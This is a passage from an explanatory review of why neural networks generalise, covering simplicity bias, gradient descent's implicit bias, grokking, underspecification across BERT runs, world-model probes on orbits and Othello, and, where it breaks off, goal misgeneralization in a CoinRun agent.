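OR has the largest share because any a that fits the labels also raises the output for inputs with two or three 1s. Parity needs b low enough to cancel that rise for two 1s and c high enough to restore it for three. A learner that drew weights at random until they fit the labels would pick OR about 45 times as often as parity.

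These shares act like description lengths. OR takes up about 34% of all the weight settings, including those that don't fit the data, which is about 2^(−1.5). Parity takes up 0.8%, or about 2^(−7). The network therefore behaves like a programming language in which OR takes 1.5 bits to write and parity takes 7. A network with a different first layer would behave like a different language.

### Random networks on seven-bit strings

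Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the same effect in larger networks. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, their bound is roughly

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b do not depend on f. No algorithm can compute the true Kolmogorov complexity, so they wrote out the function's outputs as a string of bits and measured how well a standard compression method could shorten it.

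The bound is only an upper limit. It makes complex functions rare, but a simple function can be rare too. The theory behind the bound describes the form a bias would take but does not prove that any particular network has one. The evidence that networks are biased comes from experiments.

The most thorough experiments are by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded which function each draw produced. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

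To test whether this bias explains generalisation, Mingard and colleagues compared similar networks with more and less of it. In networks with an S-shaped activation function, the bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out, so they used standard deviations of 1 and 8. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the strings until the networks got every training label right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given set of 64 labels.

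The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance.

The networks with the weaker bias still strongly favoured simplicity. The simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions 100 bits more complex are together about a million times as likely.

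Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, without modelling the training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a network with random weights computes a function of that complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks. On photographs and handwritten digits, where they could not do the full calculation, more spread-out starting weights again led to more errors on new images.

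These results address why large networks generalise at all, but not why one good network outperforms another. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

*From SLT to AIT*, a paper from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, uses volume to prove a guarantee like the one for Solomonoff induction, but for an ideal learner that considers every setting of the weights instead of every program. If a good predictor takes up a fraction 2^(−C) of the weight settings, the learner's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most about C bits, plus a small allowance for approximation. In the three-bit network, C is 1.5 for OR and 7 for parity.

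The guarantee also holds when new inputs come from a different source than the training data, because it counts only weights that match the predictor on every possible input. But it is weak if such weights are very rare. The proof does not show whether a network's biases resemble those of a universal computer. Goodfire's post suggests that they often do not, since its definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials.

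### What gradient descent adds

Volume cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient descent does not choose evenly among the weights that fit. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5. It fits the example whenever w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, so its solutions form a line.

Suppose training starts from (0, 0) with squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.05. The first step goes to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2), so training converges to (1, 2). If training starts from (5, 0) instead, the error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay there. Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 5.

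Every step is in the direction (1, 2), so training always ends at the solution nearest its starting point. From (0, 0), that is the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, which is 5 for (1, 2) and 25 for (5, 0). The loss does not include a term for the size of the weights, so this preference comes entirely from the search. Researchers call it the implicit bias of gradient descent. By contrast, a random search that draws both weights uniformly between −10 and 10 until they nearly fit is equally likely to stop anywhere on the line within that range.

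The bias also depends on how the weights enter the formula. Suppose each weight is the square of an adjustable number, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and training adjusts u₁ and u₂ in tiny steps. If w₁ and w₂ both start at 0.01, training ends near (0.16, 2.42). As the starting values approach zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5). The gradient for each u is proportional to u, so each weight grows in proportion to its current size, and the proportional growth rate of w₂ is twice that of w₁ because its input is twice as large. The data and the loss are the same, and the model can still express every function with non-negative weights, but its output on (1, 0) is now 0.16 instead of 1.

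In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much generalisation depends on gradient descent by finding weights without it. Their "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network gets every training label right. On small image problems, the resulting networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. This suggests that networks can generalise simply because functions that generalise take up more of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data.

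The problems had to be small. If a random network's outputs were like coin tosses, finding a network that fit 20 yes-or-no labels would take about a million draws, and finding one that fit 40 would take about a trillion.

Later work found that the two methods differ as networks grow. Peleg and Hein (2024) compared random and gradient-trained networks that fit the same small datasets. Extra width improved generalisation only in the gradient-trained networks, while extra depth harmed it similarly in both. Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified relative of neural networks, and proved that guess and check generalises worse as width increases, until gradient descent does better. Volume therefore explains generalisation well for small networks on small datasets, but less well for the very wide networks used in practice.

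### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a trade-off between accuracy and volume. Like the Goodfire proof, it concerns a learner that considers all possible weights at once and gives each setting a probability according to how well it fits. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare two solutions, each with the region of similar weights around it. After n examples, each region has a cost of approximately

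n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is the solution's average loss per example and λ is its local learning coefficient. The region with the lower cost has the higher probability.

The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. In simple cases, each independent direction in which the weights must be exact adds ½ to λ. The model that fits w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5 has two weights, but only moving them off the line of solutions changes the loss, so λ is ½ instead of 1. In the three-bit network with a fixed first layer, b and c do not affect the loss on the four training strings, so λ is again ½ although there are three weights. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same loss.

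For example, suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a more accurate one has λ = 50 and a loss 0.01 lower per example.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Cost of the accurate solution's extra complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | simple |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | accurate |

Below about 42,600 examples, training favors the simpler solution, even though it does measurably worse on the training data, because many more settings of the weights produce it. Above that number, training favors the more accurate solution, because the penalty for extra loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. In general, training favors the simpler solution as long as n/ln n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss.

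Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights, so it does not have to obey this rule. But it behaved similarly in an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025), cited by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. Transformers read a few examples of a linear relationship and had to predict the next value. Early in training they approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher estimated λ that memorised the relationships in the training data. More training steps had much the same effect as more examples would have on the ideal learner. This is encouraging for the theory, but it is only one task, and another well-studied case goes in the opposite order.

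### Memorising first and generalising later

Power and colleagues (2022) reported that small networks can fit their training data, do badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalise, which they called "grokking". Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small transformer that does this. Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) uses this case as a main example.

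The task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trains on about 30% of them. It soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the rest, presumably because it has stored the answers in something like a lookup table. If training continues, accuracy on the other pairs eventually rises to nearly 100% over a few thousand steps.

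By then the network contains a different program. It represents each number as an angle, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. The program has three stages:

1. The first layer turns each number a into the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k.
2. The middle layers combine these values for a and b using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.
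3. The last layer gives every possible answer c a score, which is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the chosen values of k.

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. A single value of k would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. With k = 50, the same answer scores −0.94, but an answer off by nine scores 0.99. Adding the scores for both values of k gives 2 for the right answer, 0.06 for the answer off by one and 1.87 for the answer off by nine. More values of k widen the gap. Nanda and colleagues found these calculations in the weights and confirmed their role by removing parts of the network.

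The lookup table already fitted the labels, so they cannot explain the change. In this experiment, the cause is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the error is almost zero, the gradient of the loss has little effect, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards the solution that needs smaller weights. The trigonometric program needs smaller weights because it handles all the pairs with one mechanism, while the lookup table needs something for each pair it stores. The program forms gradually while the table is still in place, and accuracy on new pairs jumps as weight decay removes the table.

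The two-weight model shows why this takes so long. Suppose it starts at (5, 0), where the error is zero, and we add a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. The weights drift along the line of solutions towards (1, 2) and stop just short of it. With a step size of 0.05, covering 99% of the distance takes about 4,600 steps. When training started from (0, 0) without the penalty, it covered 99% of the distance in seven steps. Throughout the drift, the model fits its example almost perfectly and the training error barely changes, yet the output on (1, 0) falls from 5 to about 1.

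Grokking is strong evidence that training can replace one program with a better one that fits the data no more closely, but it is weaker evidence for a general preference for short programs. The preference here comes from a penalty on large weights, and Furman says it is unclear how far this explanation extends beyond this setting. The network also learned the lookup table first, because it was quicker to learn, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' experiment the general solution came first. If training had stopped when the training error reached zero, the network would still have been using the lookup table.

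### Short programs and longer inputs

For transformers, some researchers have tried to specify the language in which simplicity should be measured. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose basic operations are easy for a transformer to carry out. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs tends to work on longer ones when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs.

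In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, transformers learned to count and to copy strings with no repeated symbols, and they could do both on inputs longer than any in their training data. Both tasks have short programs. The transformers did not extend parity or ordinary addition to longer inputs. The researchers then changed the format of the sums so that a shorter program could solve them. The network wrote the last digit first, and extra markers showed which digits belonged together. With these changes, transformers could add longer numbers than any they had been trained on.

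Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the conjecture using C-RASP, a related language based on counting. Their proof concerns an idealised learner that picks the transformer that is simplest, by a particular measure, among those that fit, so it does not show that gradient descent would do the same.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) describes C-RASP programs, which can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. A very short program computes OR by counting the 1s and checking that there is at least one. A program for majority counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the two counts. Checking that brackets balance takes seven operations. Comparing two counts shows which is larger but not whether either is odd, and parity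 has no C-RASP program that works at every length.

C-RASP made the best predictions about longer inputs in the 2026 comparison of seven theories, which is useful independent support for the original conjecture. But those predictions depended on whether a program exists, while the conjecture is also about the program's length.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues connect a program's length to the volume of weight settings that compute it. A wide transformer can run a short program using only some of its weights. If a few of the others are zero, the rest can take any value without affecting the answer, so many settings compute the same function. From this they calculate how many examples guess and check needs. For a fixed program, the number grows in proportion to L·d, where L is the number of layers and d is the width. The usual argument, which counts all the weights, gives L·d². Doubling the width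 therefore doubles the number of examples instead of quadrupling it.

This is one of the first results to turn a theorem about what transformers can express into one about learning. It assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover inputs longer than those seen in training. No experiment has yet tested whether volume plays a corresponding role in length generalisation.

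The conjecture's condition about varied data matters to people who build AI systems. If the intended function is parity, the four three-bit examples don't meet this condition, because OR also fits them all and has a shorter program. A preference for short programs would then make training more likely to find OR instead of parity.

### Is deep learning a search for simple programs?

Furman's January 2026 essay combines many of these findings into the hypothesis that deep learning works because it is a practical way to search for simple programs that explain the data. Solomonoff induction does this perfectly but requires unlimited computation. Furman does not claim to have originated the idea, which he describes as common among researchers at leading AI companies but not accepted across the field.

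Furman's direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. One case is grokking, and another is InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, which Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. Its early layers detect edges and textures, and later layers combine these into more complex parts. A unit that responds to cars gets its strongest inputs from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels in the right arrangement. The same edge detectors also help recognise other objects. Furman takes this reuse of small parts as a sign of a program, since a lookup table would have no parts to reuse.

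The indirect evidence that training prefers simple programs is broader. Approximating arbitrary functions takes exponentially many units, but a network of practical size can compute any function that has a reasonably small circuit of logic gates, which may include the functions people care about. Many functions that need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one also have a step-by-step structure. A preference for simple programs would explain why the same network generalises when trained on real labels but memorises random ones, since no short program produces random labels.

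Furman acknowledges two unsolved problems. The first is to define what it means for a network to contain a program. The definition has to depend on the weights and not only on the function, because a complete lookup table for addition modulo 113 and the trigonometric program compute the same function. But weights vary continuously, so one program can change gradually into another with no obvious boundary between them.

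The second problem is the search. Known methods of searching through all programs take exponential time or worse, while gradient descent uses only the effect of small changes. Furman suggests that related programs may lie close together in the space of weights, with simpler ones on the way to more complex ones, so that training can build a program in stages. He also notes that changing the weights in some directions has no effect on the function. Solutions with many such directions take up more volume in that space, and gradient descent has trouble leaving them because the gradient there is close to zero. Singular learning theory can measure these directions, but nobody has yet shown that they correspond to the parts of a program.

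The most serious objection from readers of the essay concerns simple functions that gradient descent does not find. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but no efficient test can tell its outputs from random ones. If gradient descent could learn such functions from examples in a reasonable time, it would break modern cryptography. Hidden parities are another example. An ideal learner that considered every possible program or setting of the weights would find both kinds of function, given enough computation. Furman accepts this, and adds that what a network learns early in training can affect what it learns later, which does not happen in an ideal learner. The hypothesis therefore has to be narrower than its name suggests. Gradient descent may favour simple programs, but only those it can reach through a series of small improvements.

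Another reader argued that training should prefer simple functions, because generalisation depends only on the function and every network of a given design has the same number of weights. Furman replies that gradient descent has access only to the network's current weights, never to a function's shortest program, and that two networks that compute the same function can behave differently when training continues. The two-weight model supports him. If w₁ and w₂ are both 1, the model computes the same function whether they are ordinary weights or squares of adjustable numbers, but the next training step produces a different function in each case.

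The same reader pointed out that a universal preference for simplicity would not explain why architecture, or adding altered copies of the training examples, matters so much. The objection is strong, because the Inception network did far better on new photographs than a plain network that fitted the same labels. If training favored simple programs in both networks, it must have measured simplicity in a different language for each, and the hypothesis does not explain why one language suits photographs better.

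The evidence from inside networks is also selective. Furman says that results as clear as the trigonometric program are very rare and mostly come from small or unusually constrained networks. He compares researchers to neuroscientists who study a games console's chip one transistor at a time and would not find the game's program, even though the chip is running it. Failing to find a program is therefore weak evidence that none exists, but this also makes the hypothesis hard to refute until somebody defines what would count as a program in a network. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that training sometimes finds compact programs, and that volume, small weights and the order of learning help determine when it does.

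## Do trained networks learn the intended rule, and do different networks learn the same one?

A network that predicts well may not have learned the rule that produced its examples, and a second network trained on the same examples may not agree with it. These are separate questions, because a hundred networks can all make the same mistake, and two networks can give the right output for every input but compute it in different ways. In experiments, networks often match the rule closely on ordinary inputs but depart from it on rare inputs or new tasks, where they can also differ widely from one another.

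### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also explains tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits learns a law like Newton's or only learns to predict orbits.

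Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

According to Newton, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. Vafa and colleagues call this information the state. Their test, the inductive bias probe, checks whether a network relies on the state when it learns something new:

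1. Invent a simple quantity that depends only on the state, and label 100 examples with it.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those examples, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions on other sequences.
3. Repeat this for 100 invented quantities.
4. Check whether sequences with similar states get similar predictions across the 100 copies.

The test uses few examples on purpose, because a learner's predictions from little data depend heavily on its inductive bias, as the no free lunch theorems imply. The orbit network did badly on the test, often giving different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

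Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A search program looked for the formula that best described the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, none of them correct. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and did not depend on distance at all. When a simple method that received the true state made the predictions, the same search returned Newton's law all five times.

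The strange formulas are probably not programs inside the network, because the search had to fit poor predictions using only a few operations, such as sines and exponentials. The simple method also had an advantage in the comparison because it received the masses directly, and a light planet's own mass is almost impossible to infer from its path. But Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where both masses can be inferred from the movements, and the best formula still wrongly made the force proportional to m₁/e^r.

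So the network came close to the right function on its training task, but what it had learned did not carry over to a closely related task. Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. After training on lists of moves, the networks in the study chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the board, it often got the board wrong. But the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one, so the network had recovered enough of the board to predict moves.

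This partial knowledge is still useful. After being trained on Othello moves, a transformer learned to judge which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

A small test on language models gave mixed evidence. For each of five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions and ten true forces, and asked for the other 440 forces. Most of the answers were poor, although text about Newton's law is common in such models' training data. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as apply the law.

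### Kepler or Newton?

The way the network received its data explains part of the failure. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token starts training with its own random list of numbers, so two neighbouring positions are at first as unrelated as two random words. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a linear formula could recover only 86% of the variation in position from the trained network's lists. They argue that a network with such an imprecise representation of position cannot calculate distances accurately enough to compute forces.

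They then trained transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the networks would learn to cope with their own errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. In their data, two positions are enough to predict the next one with Newton's method. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2, and the sun's pull at that distance is 1. Without gravity, the planet would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it towards the sun by about 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Kepler's method instead fits an ellipse to many past positions and continues along the curve.

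Liu, Sanborn and colleagues tested which method the networks used by measuring how well a linear formula could recover the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from a network's internal numbers. A score of 1 means perfect recovery.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks of the same kind, trained on the same orbits, shifted from Kepler's method towards Newton's when they could use fewer past positions. Those that could use more positions predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Selecting for accuracy would therefore have favoured the networks further from Newton's law.

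This remedy is limited because every planet in the simplified data orbited a sun of the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied, so a network would need at least a third position to work out how strong the pull was. Recovering the force with a linear formula also shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

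Adding physical information during training also helps, though only partly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens but also trained the network to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five runs, this reduced the mean squared error of 128-step forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. They also fine-tuned several versions of the network on 25 true forces per orbit and scored the predicted force directions against the true ones, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.34, while the best version, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training signal about change over time, averaged 0.54.

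More accurate forecasts did not always mean better physics, since angular momentum drifted more in the version with the most accurate forecasts than in a less accurate one. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical system and found that more complex data, pretraining and larger models helped in some conditions but did not make the models reliably robust outside their training distribution.

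### Shortcuts through step-by-step machines

Parity makes it easier to see how a network can follow a rule on most inputs and break it on others. The two-state parity machine from the first section is an automaton, a device that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state. A transformer has too few layers to use one for each symbol of a long string. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that it does not need to. It can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces 100 steps to about seven rounds. For parity, one layer can be enough. Attention adds up the 1s, and the small network after it works out whether the total is odd.

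Transformers learned shortcuts of this general kind in training. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained them on random strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata, and for each automaton the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. One of the automata computed parity, which other transformers had failed to learn on eight bits. These transformers probably succeeded because their training labels gave the correct state after every symbol.

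The parity networks failed on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. In training, each bit was a 1 with probability ½. About one in 3.5 million 100-bit strings generated this way has 75 or more 1s, and training used at most a million strings. To use the shortcut, a network has to learn whether each total is odd or even, and the data contain no examples of totals that never occur. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and fell sharply on strings longer than those in training.

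A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did transformers that wrote out each state in turn and gave more weight to recent text. A program that added up the 1s and handled every total correctly would compute parity exactly, so adding them up is not itself a mistake. The training data determined which totals the network learned to handle.

Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness in networks that predict the moves of an automaton, which steps left and right along a line of five positions. All the networks always predicted legal moves, but some made different predictions about sequences that end at the same position. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) scored 0.78.

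### A hundred networks with the same test score

Networks can also depart from the intended rule in different ways. The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

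On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic test of sentence structure, on which guessing would be right half the time. In each example below, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second sentence does not follow from the first.

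| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

To varying degrees, the networks had learned to answer that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. The standard test could not detect this because it rarely includes examples where that rule gives the wrong answer. If one question in 1,000 swapped subject and object, those questions would separate the best and worst networks' scores by only 0.066 percentage points. In the last row, all 100 networks gave the same wrong answer almost every time, so agreement between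 networks is poor evidence that they are right.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a network reaches. Later work on the same 100 networks supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the networks that handled word order relatively well and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

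*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made the general problem widely known under the name underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in use. This is a practical form of the counting argument about unseen inputs, except that real training reaches only some of the functions that fit the data.

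Making a model larger does not necessarily reduce the variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. After removing the variation that comes from the choice of test questions, the paper estimates a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Fine-tuning large models on small datasets can be unstable, so this result may not hold for other tasks.

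Both BERT studies varied only the last stage of training. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated too. Repeating pretraining a hundred times would be extremely expensive for the largest language models, so there is much less direct evidence about how two separately trained models of that size would differ on rare inputs.

### The same answers from different programs

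Two networks can also give the same output for every input while running different programs. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues call the angle-adding program that a transformer learned for addition modulo 113 the Clock. They show that similar networks often learn another method, which they call the Pizza.

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. For 8 and 6, this point lies in the direction of 7. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, it lies in the direction of 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and that line stands for the answer 2. The method fails for 4 and 10, whose midpoint is the centre. A network can handle such cases by repeating the calculation with the numbers arranged differently around the circle.

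The method a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention, and small changes in these could cause a sudden switch. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side. If both methods give the right answer to every sum, they compute the same function.

Networks that produce the same output can differ internally, and the difference may matter when training continues. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks that produce the same picture. Some came from gradient descent and others from an open-ended process in which small changes accumulated over many generations. The evolved networks tended to have separate parts for separate features of the picture. In the networks trained by gradient descent, information about a single feature was scattered, and parts that should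 have been independent affected each other.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that gradient descent generally tends to produce this disorder, and that it could make networks worse at generalising and at learning new things. A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, so the comparison is better evidence that identical outputs can come from different mechanisms than that large models are disordered.

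### Are networks converging on one picture of the world?

Other researchers think that different networks are coming to represent inputs in more similar ways. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes on the way to its output. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

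Huh and colleagues mainly measure whether two networks treat the same items as similar. For each item in a collection, such as a photograph with its caption, its neighbours in a network are the items with the most similar representations. The score is the fraction of an item's neighbours in one network that are also its neighbours in the other. With ten neighbours out of 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Larger vision and language models agreed more with each other, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

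One of their explanations is that the more tasks a model learns, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Park tested this idea directly in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). Small transformers learned geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding distances or angles. They were given an arbitrary number for each city but never its coordinates. Networks trained on single tasks learned quite different representations. Those trained on two or three tasks had an average similarity of about 0.85 out of 1 in most of the layers measured, even when they had no task in common. Single-task networks were about as accurate on their tasks, so the variety of tasks seems to have caused the convergence.

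This is good evidence for one mechanism, although Park used a single architecture and small models. The wider hypothesis faces several objections:

- **The result depends on the measure.** According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers count shared neighbours.
- **Some of the agreement may be accidental.** Gröger and colleagues challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes their view, part of the apparent alignment may reflect a growing number of possible chance correlations.
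- **Correlation does not settle what a representation is about.** *The Concept of Representation in ML* also makes this philosophical objection. In the three-bit example, the number of 1s, OR and parity are all equal on the four labelled strings, so a unit that follows one of them there follows all three.
- **It is unclear what the networks are converging on.** *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the underlying reality Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it.

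Huh and colleagues do offer a more exact proposal. They suggest that multiplying two items' representations together, number by number, and adding up the results should give

log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))],

which measures how much more often events a and b occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs in 10% of scenes and both occur in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance would predict. A network with such a representation would have a record of what tends to go with what, but it would still need further weights to turn that record into an answer.

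### Why similar representations can give different answers

Those further weights are one reason convergence and underspecification can both be real. Two copies of the three-bit network from the first section could have the same first layer but different output weights, so that one computes OR and the other parity. Their first-layer representations would be identical on all eight strings, so any measure of similarity would give them a perfect score, but the networks would give different answers on three of the strings.

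Two networks' representations can also differ in ways that barely change their similarity score, which is usually an average over a sample of ordinary inputs. If one input in 1,000 is of a rare type, the networks could represent that type in completely different ways and their average score would fall by only about 0.001. Training on more tasks rules out many functions, but it cannot distinguish between two functions that differ only on inputs that none of the tasks include.

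Park's experiment provides a third reason, based on what happens when a trained network learns something new. A network trained on all seven tasks had a clear map of the world in its representations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the network on examples that included them. When the examples gave angles between the new cities and others, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when they gave distances, it could use them only for distances. Combining distances with another task often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other task alone, and a formula that read positions from the map placed the new cities with errors nearly ten times as large as when distances were left out. A network trained with the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others. The same architecture could therefore represent the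 new cities correctly, but gradient descent did not reach weights that did so when the network was fine-tuned on distances.

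## Why is good behaviour in training not enough?

A policy is a function from situations to actions. Training can reward or correct a system's actions only in the situations it meets during training, so policies that earn the same reward there can act very differently later. Researchers have produced examples of this in video games and language models, but they disagree about how often to expect it in more capable systems.

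### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for actions instead of labels with the right answers. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

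The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, just as OR and parity fit the same four labelled strings. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin.

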